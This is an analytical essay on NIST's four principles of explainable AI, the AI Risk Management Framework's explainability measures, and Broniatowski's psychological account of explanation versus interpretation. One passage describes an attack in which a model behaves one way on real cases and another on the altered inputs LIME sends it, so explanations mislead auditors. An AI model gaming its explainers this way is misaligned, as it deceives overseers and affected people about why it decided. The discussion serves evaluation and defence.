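# Measuring AI Explainability and Interpretability Against NIST's Four Principles

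## What NIST's four principles say

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems do. AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, which treatment a doctor recommends and what sentence a defendant receives, so applicants, doctors, engineers and regulators have good reason to ask why a system gave a particular answer. Some systems are simple enough that a person can find the reason by inspecting the model itself. For the rest, including nearly every large neural network, researchers have written separate tools that produce an explanation afterwards. These explanations can sound sensible but misdescribe what happened inside the system, and such errors are hard to detect from the outside.

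The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, specializes in measurement and came to explainable AI with that interest. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed that an explainable system should give an explanation, that the people who receive it should understand it, that the explanation should be accurate, and that the system should stay within the limits of its knowledge. They meant the principles to guide later measurement, and only for systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable. Their motive was partly legal, and they cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as rules that require automated decisions to come with information about the reasoning behind them.

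### From the draft to the final report

The report, NISTIR 8312, took about a year to go from draft to final version. NIST's *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) opened the draft to public comment from August 17 to October 15, 2020. "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability," said Jonathon Phillips, the NIST engineer who led the project, in NIST's news release. NIST's published list of responses has 54 entries, from banks, insurers, technology companies, advocacy groups and individual researchers. An online workshop followed on January 26–28, 2021, and NIST counted 563 attendees. Phillips and colleagues published the final version on September 29, 2021.

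ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) reprinted the opening of the draft, so it is possible to set the two wordings side by side.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems deliver evidence or reasons for "all outputs" | A system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons for outputs, processes or both |
| Meaningful | "Individual users" can understand the explanations | The "intended consumer(s)" can understand the explanations |
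| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the process behind the output | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, the system's process, or both |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under the conditions of its design *or* with sufficient confidence | The system operates only under the conditions of its design *and* with sufficient confidence |

The smallest edit, from "or" in the draft to "and" in the final version, may matter most. Under the draft, a program for naming birds could receive a photograph of an apple, label it a cardinal with high confidence, and still satisfy the principle, because confidence alone was enough. The final version rules this out by requiring both conditions.

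NIST also removed the word "all". The consulting firm PwC (2020) had objected that the draft required an explanation every time, whether or not anybody needed one, and wanted the requirement to depend on the risk of harm. The draft defined an output as the result of a query, and NIST broadened the final definition to cover actions. Roth (2020), of the University of Maryland, had pointed out that trading algorithms and self-driving vehicles produce actions directly, with no human in between to read a recommendation. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Comments to NIST on Explainable AI Principles* (2021) had requested the same change for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. NIST did not adopt Roth's other proposal, a fifth principle under which developers would verify a system's possible behavior before running it.

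### The definitions and what each principle requires

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". The output is the outcome of a task or the action a system takes, such as a loan decision, a list of films or the steering of a car. The process is everything that underlies the system, including its design, workflow, documentation and the data its developers used. An explanation of the process can sometimes account for an error that no explanation of a single output would. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a program trained on cardinals only in low-resolution summer photographs, and on a similar species in sharper winter ones. The program may well misidentify a cardinal in the snow, and an explanation of that error has to include the difference between the two sets of photographs.

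The Explanation principle requires only that some evidence or reasoning exist. Phillips and colleagues state that the principle is independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative or intelligible, and that it sets no metric of quality. A lender that attached the reason "insufficient income" to every rejection, whatever the actual cause, would comply with this principle. The other three principles contain all the quality requirements.

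A system meets the Meaningful principle if the intended recipient understands the explanation. This makes it a fact about a particular audience, and the same text can pass with one reader and fail with another. A developer who is hunting for a fault needs something different from a customer, and the customer's own needs shift as she gains experience with the system. Phillips illustrated the point in the NIST news release with two characters from *Star Trek*: a doctor may want Spock's technical account of why the machine recommends a treatment, while the patient wants Kirk's account of how it bears on his life. (A companion report by David Broniatowski, one of the co-authors, separates explaining a system from interpreting its output.)

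Explanation Accuracy requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process, which neither of the two preceding principles requires. Many researchers call this property faithfulness.

The Knowledge Limits principle requires a system to identify cases it was not built for, or in which its answer is unreliable, and to withhold judgment in them. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies birds by species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, which is outside the program's domain, the program should respond that it could find no bird in the image. If the user submits a blurred photograph of a bird, the query is within the domain, but the program's confidence in its best guess falls below an internal threshold. It should then respond that there is a bird but the image is too poor to identify it. Both responses also explain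 why the program did not name a species.

The Future of Life Institute noted that a typical trained classifier is built on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the classes it saw in training. A program trained only on bird species cannot answer "none of these" when shown an apple; it divides its confidence among the species and names the highest. The institute therefore thought that a bare probability should not count as meeting the knowledge limits principle, which it called perhaps the most important of the four. PwC doubted that users always want to hear about uncertainty, such as a passenger whose self-driving car reports 65% confidence that it has detected a pedestrian. It suggested building the limit into the surrounding procedure, for instance by asking the passenger to take the wheel when conditions worsen.

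### A right decision can come with a false reason

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct. Suppose a lender's system approves a woman's loan and reports her low debt as the reason. The approval was correct if she repays and incorrect if she defaults. Either way, the explanation is accurate only if her low debt drove the approval, rather than something else such as her ZIP code.

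| | Low debt drove the approval (true reason) | ZIP code drove the approval (false reason) |
|---|---|---|
| She repays (right decision) | A good loan, and she knows what to keep up | A good loan, but she watches her debts when her address did the work |
| She defaults (wrong decision) | A bad loan, and the lender knows which rule to examine | A bad loan, and the lender repairs a rule that was not at fault |

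The lender can learn which row it is in by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. It cannot learn the column this way, because the system gives the same explanation in both and the borrower's later behavior doesn't show whether that explanation is true. Researchers have had standard measures of decision accuracy for years because decisions can be checked against outcomes. Explanation accuracy can be checked only if somebody establishes by other means what the model relied on, and its metrics were still in development in 2021. An explanation in the right-hand column can also hide a breach of law. In its comments on the draft, Microsoft (2020) mentioned ZIP code as a feature that a system may unintentionally use as a proxy for race, which lenders may not consider.

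### Why accuracy and meaningfulness pull apart

A full description of a system's workings may be accurate but useless to most readers, and making it short and clear may mean leaving out nearly everything. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who explains the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and her parents. They also cite a US National Weather Service alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The first two words are the explanation and the rest is the instruction. By some metrics the explanation would score badly on accuracy, because it omits why forecasters declared the warning. But the public has to understand it at once and take shelter, and a paragraph on radar readings would delay them. An engineer debugging the warning software would need a long, technical account of its internal steps.

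The tornado alert is incomplete, but it is true that a tornado warning is in force. The loan system gives a false explanation when it cites debt after relying on a ZIP code, and brevity does not excuse this. The final report reasonably allows flexibility in accuracy metrics so that simple explanations can pass. However, a metric that tolerates missing detail must still detect a false reason, which is difficult when both explanations are one line long.

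Phillips and colleagues handle this variety by sorting explanations by purpose and style. (The draft had five "types", such as user benefit and societal acceptance, which the engineering association IEEE criticized as overlapping and incomplete.) Purpose is the reason someone wants an explanation. A builder wants to find faults, for example, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets the rules. Style has three elements: level of detail, format, and degree of interaction. Detail ranges from sparse to extensive, and the format may be text, a graphic, speech, or a siren whose pitch carries information. Most methods in 2021 were declarative, meaning that the system gives one fixed kind of explanation with no further exchange. In one-way interaction, a person can put different queries to the system. In two-way interaction, the system can also question the person. Phillips and colleagues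 knew of no system capable of two-way interaction, but chatbots that run on large language models now do it routinely.

### The main kinds of explanation

A **self-interpretable model** is its own explanation, so there is little question of whether the explanation is accurate. For example, a short decision tree for loans might reject applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, reject any others who have missed a payment this year, and approve the rest. Anyone can follow an application through these steps. Some researchers hold that making models this clear leads to worse decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models instead of building interpretable ones perpetuates bad practice and can do great harm. In her comments on NIST's draft, Rudin (2020) complained that it treated interpretable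 models as an afterthought and misreported her as saying that people should avoid deep neural networks for high-stakes decisions. She recommends interpretable neural networks for tasks such as computer vision. The final report uses nearly the words she proposed to describe her view that nobody should assume interpretability reduces accuracy, and that a high-stakes decision calls for an interpretable model unless one can prove that none performs as well.

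**Surrogate models and LIME.** All the other methods here are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains a model that nobody can read directly. Many only need to send the model inputs and collect its outputs, without access to its interior. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, in the hope that what holds for the imitation holds for the original. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explainer) fits a surrogate to explain a single decision. It generates inputs close to the one in question, runs the complex model on each, fits a simple model such as a regression to the outputs, and reports the simple model's weight for each feature. For a photograph, it divides the image into patches, blacks out random selections of them, and records how the output changes.

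Rudin told NIST that surrogates are approximations and do not deserve to be called explanations. Her example was COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replied that the inference fails because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and an imitation can match the original's outputs closely while relying on different variables. Her objection invalidates ProPublica's argument but does not show that COMPAS is free of bias. Developers can also exploit this mismatch. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a model behaves one way on real cases and another way on the slightly altered inputs that LIME sends it, so LIME's explanation describes behavior that real applicants never encounter.

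**Shapley values and SHAP.** SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. A feature "joins" the game when its actual value replaces a default value, and its Shapley value is the change it makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the features could join:

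*Shapley value of feature i = average over all orders of [output with i and the features before it − output with only the features before it]*

Suppose a loan model gives 50 points to an applicant with default values, 60 when only income is set to its actual value, 70 when only debt is, and 90 when both are. Income adds 10 points if it is set first and 20 if it is set after debt, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Debt adds 20 or 30, so its value is 25. Together they account for the full 40-point difference. Ten features can be set in more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually has to estimate the average or find a shortcut. Different default values would change the scores. The commenters disagreed about how far to trust Shapley values. PwC listed SHAP values among the "rough approximations" that make the accuracy principle hard to comply with. Burt and Hall (2020), writing for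 the legal and technical advisory firm bnh.ai in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, considered them more stable than the alternatives.

A saliency map colors each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the classification. A map for "cardinal" might highlight the bird's head. Grad-CAM, a popular version, works on any convolutional network, the standard type of neural network for images. The map shows which parts of the image influenced the classification, but not what the network detected there, which could be the crest or just the color red. Phillips and colleagues also report research by Kindermans and colleagues in which a small change to the input greatly altered which pixels many of these methods marked as relevant.

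A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have approved her with $4,000 less debt. Usually many different changes would have worked, and the system shows one, ideally the smallest. Counterfactuals reveal little about how a model works, which appeals to companies with trade secrets to protect. They are also easy to check, since one can submit the altered application and see whether the decision changes. But even an accurate counterfactual gives only one way to get a different decision, and it may omit most of the reasons the applicant was rejected.

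### What NIST left open

Phillips and colleagues set no thresholds for the share of readers who must understand an explanation or for how accurate it must be. They review how other researchers have tested meaningfulness, for example by asking people to predict a model's output, and accuracy, for example by deleting the pixels an explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's score falls. They do not say which test an organization should prefer, and they warn that accuracy metrics "may not be universal or absolute". They discuss no evaluation of knowledge limits, saying that little work on this existed.

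Burt and Hall asked NIST for concrete ways to measure the accuracy of explanations. They said lenders feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation method only to learn that it was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. They offered three tests from their own practice: run the method on simulated data where the true drivers are known, compare its results with explanations from an older and more transparent model, and check whether explanations stay the same after slight changes to the data or the model. Microsoft, by contrast, called universal metrics impractical because audiences and situations differ so much. That objection is stronger against a single pass mark than against the tests Burt and Hall proposed, because whether a ZIP code drove an approval does not depend on who reads the explanation, even if different readers need to hear different things.

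Comparing machines with people does not yield a threshold either. Phillips and colleagues reviewed psychological research on how well humans meet the same four principles and found that they do so only to a limited degree. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for selections they had never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognize someone, even when they recognize the face correctly, so they too can make a good decision and give a false reason for it. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take human performance as an acceptable standard for machines and asked NIST to call it only a baseline. The final report uses the term "baseline" but does not specify how much better than people a machine should be.

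NIST planned to go further with an eventual "metrologist's guide to AI systems", which it announced on its web page on the subject, *AI Research* (2020). The page now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it. The AI Risk Management Framework, a broader NIST document, addresses what organizations should test.

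## What NIST's risk framework asks organizations to test

NIST returned to explainable AI in its AI Risk Management Framework, guidance on how to find and reduce the risks of AI systems. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released version 1.0 (AI RMF 1.0) in January 2023. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and meant for organizations of any size in any sector. It has four functions. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities an organization needs at every stage. Map covers working out the context in which a system will operate and the risks that come with it. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers what to do about the results.

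Each function consists of numbered outcomes, and the one for explainability is Measure 2.9. For each outcome, NIST's Playbook suggests actions for reaching it and questions to answer in writing. Organizations may use as many or as few of these suggestions as they like.

### Explainability and interpretability

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with others such as safety and privacy. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". In a loan system, explainability would cover how income and debt combine into a score. Interpretability would cover what a score of 620 means for the applicant, perhaps that the bank will refuse her until she pays off a credit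 card.

Both definitions closely follow NIST's psychology report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021). Broniatowski defined interpretation as the ability to relate a model's output to the system's "designed functional purpose" and to its users' goals, values and preferences, and explanation as the ability "to accurately describe the mechanism, or implementation, that led to an algorithm's output". The framework's corresponding definition keeps the mechanism but drops the word "accurately", so an incorrect representation would also fit it. The framework follows the *Four Principles* report less closely. NIST recommends fitting descriptions to a user's role, knowledge and skill, which amounts to the Meaningful principle, and refers readers to both 2021 reports, but does not restate the four principles.

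The two documents also disagree about whether explainability or interpretability covers why a system made a decision. Broniatowski's example is a classifier that sorts job applicants' résumés. He wrote that learning why it marked one candidate "not eligible" requires looking at the algorithm's details, such as the reference candidates it took from its training data and how this candidate compared with them. In his terms, that is an explanation. The framework assigns "how" a system reached a decision to explainability. It assigns "why" the system did so, and what the decision means to the user, to interpretability. This difference could affect testing. An organization that treats the reason for a refusal as a matter of interpretation may check whether applicants understand the reason but not whether it matches the algorithm's mechanism.

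This part of the framework rests on NIST's stated assumption that people perceive risk when they cannot make sense of a system's output. That is surely true of some risks, but a risk can remain even when the output makes sense. For example, an applicant may read that her debts were too high, and understand that explanation, when her ZIP code decided the matter.

### Measure 2.9 and the Playbook's actions

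Measure 2.9 describes an outcome in which "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and people interpret its output in the context identified under the Map function. NIST's Playbook page, *Measure*, lists eleven suggested actions for achieving this outcome. NIST does not match the actions to the four principles or specify what evidence would show that each is complete, but readers can infer both from the wording.

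| Suggested action | Principle it tests | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that systems produce explainable models, post-hoc explanations and audit logs | Explanation | A stored explanation for every decision in a sample from the logs |
| Use inherently explainable models when possible | Explanation accuracy | The deployed model itself or, if the organization chose an opaque one, proof that it outperformed the readable alternatives |
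| Before deployment, gather feedback on whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable | Meaningful | Readers' correct answers to questions about the explanation, reported separately for each audience |
| Document the model's type, features, training data, decision thresholds and proposed uses | Explanation (of the process); Knowledge limits in part | A record that also names the uses for which the system is unsuitable |
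| Report performance and errors across demographic groups and other segments | Knowledge limits in part | Error rates that show where the system is unreliable |
| Explain the system by several methods, and test for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability | Explanation accuracy; Meaningful | Results for each property, and an account of the cases in which the methods disagree |
| Assess local and global fidelity, ambiguity, interactivity and resilience to manipulation, among other properties | Explanation accuracy; Meaningful | Fidelity around single decisions and across all of them, and the outcome of attempted attacks |
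| Test the quality of explanations with end users and other groups | Meaningful | Results from the intended audience, not from the developers' colleagues |
| Secure development against the gaming of explanations | Explanation accuracy | Proof that the model treats an explainer's altered inputs as it treats real cases |
| Test for changes in the model over time | Explanation accuracy; Knowledge limits | The earlier tests, repeated after each update |
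| Use data statements and model cards (short standard documents on a dataset or model) | Explanation | Documents that match the version in use |

Measure 2.9 barely covers knowledge limits. None of its actions involves checking whether a system declines cases outside its scope, because the framework addresses operation beyond a system's knowledge limits under safety, in Measure 2.6.

The action on inherently explainable models contributes most to explanation accuracy, because such a model is its own explanation. NIST's examples include decision trees, rule-based models, penalized linear models, and newer types such as explainable boosting machines. The qualification "when possible or available" makes the action weaker than Rudin's position, which would require an organization to prove that no interpretable model performs as well.

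NIST suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Their feedback can show whether an explanation is clear and understandable, but not whether it is accurate. For example, neither a loan applicant nor a loan officer reading the same printout can tell whether the applicant's debt or her ZIP code drove the refusal. An engineer with access to the model could find out by experimenting on it.

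NIST recommends testing explanations for fidelity because they "may not accurately summarize complex systems", though its Playbook entry gives no formula for fidelity or the other properties it lists. Researchers usually measure fidelity as the share of cases in which a surrogate's output matches that of the model it imitates. Suppose a lender's model decides by ZIP code alone, and people in the favored ZIP codes mostly have low debts. A surrogate that considers only debt might agree with the model on 950 of 1,000 applications. Its fidelity would be 95%, but the reason it gives would be false in all 1,000. Testing for consistency and robustness would not reveal the error, since a system that always gives debt as the reason is perfectly consistent.

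NIST also offers four documentation questions for Measure 2.9. One is what level of explainability or interpretability the system's purpose requires, so the organization sets its own standard. Another is how often, and how, to check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable. A lender could answer with either a quarterly experiment on the model or a manager's yearly rereading of the model card. The other two are where the data came from and what information outsiders, including regulators and the people affected, can get. Under Measure 2.7, on security, NIST also asks organizations that buy a system from someone else how they will ensure a level of explainability or interpretability.

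Some of NIST's more useful suggestions are under other headings. Measure 2.8, on transparency and accountability, includes testing explanations for "calibration" with operators, end users, decision makers and the people affected by the system's decisions. Calibration here appears to mean fitting an explanation to its audience, not matching a system's confidence to its accuracy. NIST also suggests counting complaints and how often staff override the system. Under Measure 3.1, organizations would record cases in which an explanation was not enough to trace an error. These records might expose a false explanation. For example, if a lender fixes its debt rule but keeps making the same bad loans, debt was probably not the cause.

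Measure 4.2 gives less helpful guidance. One of its actions is to evaluate users' satisfaction and whether they consider the output explainable and interpretable, but people may be satisfied with a fluent explanation that is wrong. The Playbook's own reading list for Measure 2.9 includes a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

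### When a metric is weak or missing

Under NIST's Measure 1.1, organizations select metrics for the most significant risks first and document any risk or characteristic that they "will not – or cannot –" measure. The Playbook adds that they should record how they chose their metrics, which ones they considered but did not use, and why they left something unmeasured. A lender might record that it explains refusals with SHAP, and that it considered experiments to check the resulting scores but ran none because its vendor limits access to the model. A later reviewer could see that nobody has tested explanation accuracy and judge whether the reason is adequate.

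This provision is a modest safeguard. It covers both properties that nobody knows how to measure and properties that the organization preferred not to measure, and NIST sets no standard for an adequate justification. An organization that ranks false explanations low among its risks may never test for them.

For risks without a usable metric, Measure 3.2 suggests other ways of monitoring, such as appeals against faulty outputs, research with users, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find faults. Appeals will catch some errors, such as a wrong figure for an applicant's debts, because she knows the right one. But she cannot contest the influence of a ZIP code that the explanation omits.

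Measure 2.13 is about the metrics themselves. NIST warns that measurement approaches can be "oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance", and that metrics may reflect factors unrelated to what they are meant to measure. NIST suggests reviewing whether each metric is effective at identifying risks, whether it helps people find and remove errors, and whether the people affected find it acceptable. If a metric is overly complex, a plain description may be better.

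The fidelity score from the loan example would be a good candidate for this review. The lender could build a small test model that uses only ZIP codes, produce an explanation that cites debt, and see how the metric scores it. A score of 95% would show that the metric cannot detect a false reason. A low score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the lender knows the test model's reasons but not those of the model it actually uses. The entry for Measure 2.13 does not specify this check or any other. Measure 1.3 is clearer about who should do the checking, listing internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both.

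### No required metric and no pass mark

NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics" to human judgment. An organization may measure fidelity, consistency, users' comprehension or a metric of its own, and it may set the threshold at 70% or above 99%. The framework also contains no procedure for finding out what a model relied on when it made a decision. I think this is the most serious of the three omissions, because a threshold is of little use if the underlying measurement is poor.

 

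There are good reasons for this flexibility. NIST wrote the framework for every sector and every use, so Microsoft's objection to universal metrics applies here. The methods are also immature. If NIST had made fidelity compulsory in 2023, organizations would have optimized for it, and the lender with the ZIP code model would have passed. Industry also values the approach. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department in February 2026 to ask it to preserve the framework's core structure. They praised its "common language" and its voluntary, non-prescriptive approach, which they said lets it work across jurisdictions. They have an interest in continuity, since they say companies have "invested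 heavily in implementing it".

An organization can follow the framework without testing whether its explanations are accurate. A lender could attach SHAP scores to each refusal, show them to twenty customers who find them clear, fill in a model card, and note under Measure 1.1 that it does not measure explanation accuracy. This would not count as a failure under Measure 2.9. US lenders have a stricter legal duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires a creditor to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski). The lender could therefore carry out much of the Playbook and still not know whether its refusal letters are lawful.

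NIST could ask every organization that issues explanations to run at least one accuracy test of its choice and report the result. For some large models, there may be no credible test available, and the requirement would produce meaningless numbers. The organization could then say so under Measure 1.1, and people who rely on the system would at least know that its explanations are unverified. It is hard to tell whether a stricter framework would work better in practice, because in 2023 NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

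### The revision

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as "in progress", with the Playbook to follow, and it does not appear to have published a draft since. NIST has continued to build on version 1.0. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, dated April 7, 2026, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

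None of the deletions the White House requested concerns explainability, and the associations that wrote to the Commerce Department expected only "targeted modifications", so Measures 2.9, 1.1 and 2.13 may well survive unchanged. The request on diversity, equity and inclusion could affect some of the Playbook's suggestions, such as reporting errors across demographic groups under Measure 2.9 or evaluating a "demographically diverse" internal team under Measure 1.3, but this is a guess until NIST releases a revised text.

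The successor to AI RMF 1.0 may also drop "AI" from its title. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order has federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in their non-statutory documents and official communications. NIST (2026) used the new term in November for a draft report on attacks against machine learning.

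## Psychological theory of how people interpret and explain

In the psychology report that NIST used for the definitions in its risk framework, Broniatowski argues that explaining and interpreting are separate mental processes. Explaining concerns the mechanism behind an output, while interpreting concerns what the output means for a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The driver can act without knowing about fuel flow, but the mechanic needs the explanation to make the repair.

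Broniatowski concluded that designers should treat explainability and interpretability as separate requirements. In his view, developers mostly need explanations to fix faults, while users, policymakers and regulators mostly need interpretations. He is probably wrong about some regulators, because an official who suspects that a lender uses ZIP codes as a stand-in for race has to know the mechanism.

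### An antibiotic recommendation in both forms

Broniatowski's fullest example is a system that advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for a respiratory infection. Antibiotics kill bacteria but not viruses, so the advice depends on how likely the infection is to be bacterial. The system is a logistic regression, which gives each symptom a weight, adds up the weights for the symptoms a patient has, and converts the total, z, into a probability:

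*probability that the illness is bacterial = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

Suppose the model starts from −3, adds 1 for a fever and subtracts 0.5 for a cough. A patient with both scores −2.5, which corresponds to a 7.6% chance of a bacterial illness. In Broniatowski's example, the chance is between 5% and 10%, and the system recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests.

The explanation lists the weights and the patient's symptoms and uses them to calculate the probability. The interpretation starts with what people care about. Patients want to get better and avoid side effects, and unnecessary prescriptions harm others by promoting antibiotic resistance. It then tells the doctor that the likelihood of antibiotics helping is "virtually nil", that they could have uncomfortable side effects, and that needless use could hurt other people. Both versions end with the same recommendation.

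A doctor can act on the interpretation more easily than on the number, but somebody had to decide that 5–10% counts as "virtually nil". A doctor with a frail patient might consider a one-in-ten chance of bacterial infection a real possibility and prescribe to be safe, and Broniatowski accepts that expert physicians sometimes do this. The same probability supports opposite interpretations, so whoever writes one of them into the software has largely made the decision. Showing how the system reached a low probability does not necessarily make people more relaxed about it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants recommended a confirmatory test in 51% of negative cases when an AI system displayed each feature's contribution, against 30% when they had the Centor score, a standard symptom checklist.

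The antibiotic interpretation is sound as long as the probability is right, whichever symptoms produced it. In Broniatowski's other main example, an algorithm recommends that a landlord reject an applicant, and the interpretation is that she has no rental history and should build one. He points out that she can follow this advice without knowing anything about machine learning. But the advice works only if her missing history caused the rejection. If her ZIP code caused it, she could pay rent on time for two years and still be rejected. An interpretation that includes advice on what to change therefore contains a claim about how the algorithm reached its recommendation, and someone still has to check that claim.

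### Fuzzy-trace theory

Broniatowski based his account on fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain how people remember information and use it to make decisions. Suppose a woman planning a trip to the beach reads that the chance of rain is 6.1342%. According to the theory, she stores several representations of this forecast. The verbatim representation is the number itself, and the gist is its bottom-line meaning, perhaps "essentially no chance of rain". She forms them in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the number, so she could remember the number exactly and still not know whether to go.

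People can form gists at several levels of precision. The coarsest puts things in categories, typically "some" and "none", and a finer one ranks them as "more" or "less". When people make a decision, they prefer the least precise representation that still separates their options. If there is some chance of rain on Saturday and essentially none on Sunday, a woman choosing a day for the beach needs only the categories. If there is some chance on both days, she has to judge which day has the lower chance. If Saturday is drier but Sunday is warmer, ranking the days isn't enough either, and she may have to compare exact figures. At every level she also draws on values from long-term memory, such as that a dry beach is fun and a wet one isn't.

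Reyna and Brainerd hold that people rely more on gist as they gain expertise, because they learn which details they can ignore, while novices keep to the literal facts. This contrasts with the view of many psychologists that intuition is a primitive process that causes errors and that careful calculation is the remedy. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sorted decisions about launching cargo missions into "costly" and "costless", and research in which physicians made good treatment decisions even though their probability estimates were wrong. The interviews in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* provide a little support from users of AI. A senior nurse said that junior staff are "the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people", though only two interviewees mentioned experience.

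One Health Trust (2017) described better evidence that gist affects real decisions. Researchers surveyed 69 emergency clinicians and compared their answers with the antibiotics they prescribed for respiratory infections over 17 months. Clinicians who worried about side effects and resistance prescribed less than those who did not. Actual prescriptions are more convincing than choices on a questionnaire, but the comparison cannot show whether the beliefs or the prescribing habits came first. Clinicians who prescribe out of habit may have come to believe that antibiotics are harmless because the belief justifies the habit. Reyna has since applied the theory to patients too. *Providing the Gist of Medical Expertise* (Edelson and Reyna, 2023) proposed using it to resolve the dilemma that guidelines create when they call for detailed facts that may confuse patients.

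### Four classifiers that cannot exist

To show how an expert reads numbers, Broniatowski invented four classifiers that detect malicious accounts on a social media platform. Accuracy is the share of all accounts that a classifier labels correctly, precision is the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that it flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column, which is not in his table, gives the accuracy implied by his precision and recall if half of the accounts are malicious.

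| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy implied with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.267 | 0.563 | 0.897 | 0.692 | 0.600 |
| Support vector machine | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.858 |
| k-nearest-neighbor | 0.524 | 0.834 | 0.637 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| Logistic regression | 0.907 | 0.859 | 0.617 | 0.718 | 0.758 |

Broniatowski suggests that a novice would choose the support vector machine for its perfect precision and high F1, while an expert would find that precision "too good to be true" and suspect a programming error. The expert would reject k-nearest-neighbor because its 52.4% accuracy is hardly better than a coin toss, so the gist she takes from it is "no accuracy." She would realize that reversing Naive Bayes's labels would raise its accuracy from 26.7% to 73.3%. She would still choose logistic regression over Naive Bayes for its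 higher precision, because removing an innocent user's account does more harm than missing a malicious one.

The example is a useful illustration of gist, but its figures are impossible. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious accounts. With a recall of 0.897, Naive Bayes flags 897 of them, and with a precision of 0.563, it must also flag about 696 innocent accounts. Even if the data contained no other innocent accounts, it would be right in 897 of 1,696 cases, or 53%, so its accuracy cannot be as low as the reported 26.7%. By the same calculation, the accuracy of k-nearest-neighbor must be at least 56.5%, not the reported 52.4%. The figures for the support vector machine and logistic regression are each possible, but they cannot come from the same data, because 94% of accounts would have to be malicious for the first and 19% for the second. Broniatowski also describes the F1 scores of logistic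 regression and Naive Bayes as equal, though they are 0.718 and 0.692.

These errors undermine the expert's reasoning. She treats 52.4% accuracy as a coin toss because she assumes that the classes are balanced, but if they were, the stated precision and recall would make k-nearest-neighbor 75.5% accurate, about as accurate as the logistic regression she prefers. Her suspicion of the support vector machine is also less justified than it seems. Broniatowski explains that a model can achieve perfect precision by catching very few cases, but this one catches 71.6% of them. The expert's gists sound sensible, and readers can see that they do not fit the data only by doing the verbatim arithmetic. The example nevertheless reappeared in a later slide presentation by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*.

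### Why no single measure fits everyone

People also differ in how well they turn details into meaning. Numeracy, or skill with numbers, helps them make sense of percentages and fractions. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether someone stops to check a tempting first answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. High scorers are less prone to framing effects, in which people change their choice when someone describes the same odds as a gain instead of a loss. Need for cognition is a person's willingness to make mental effort, and people with more of it tend to answer several versions of a risk problem consistently.

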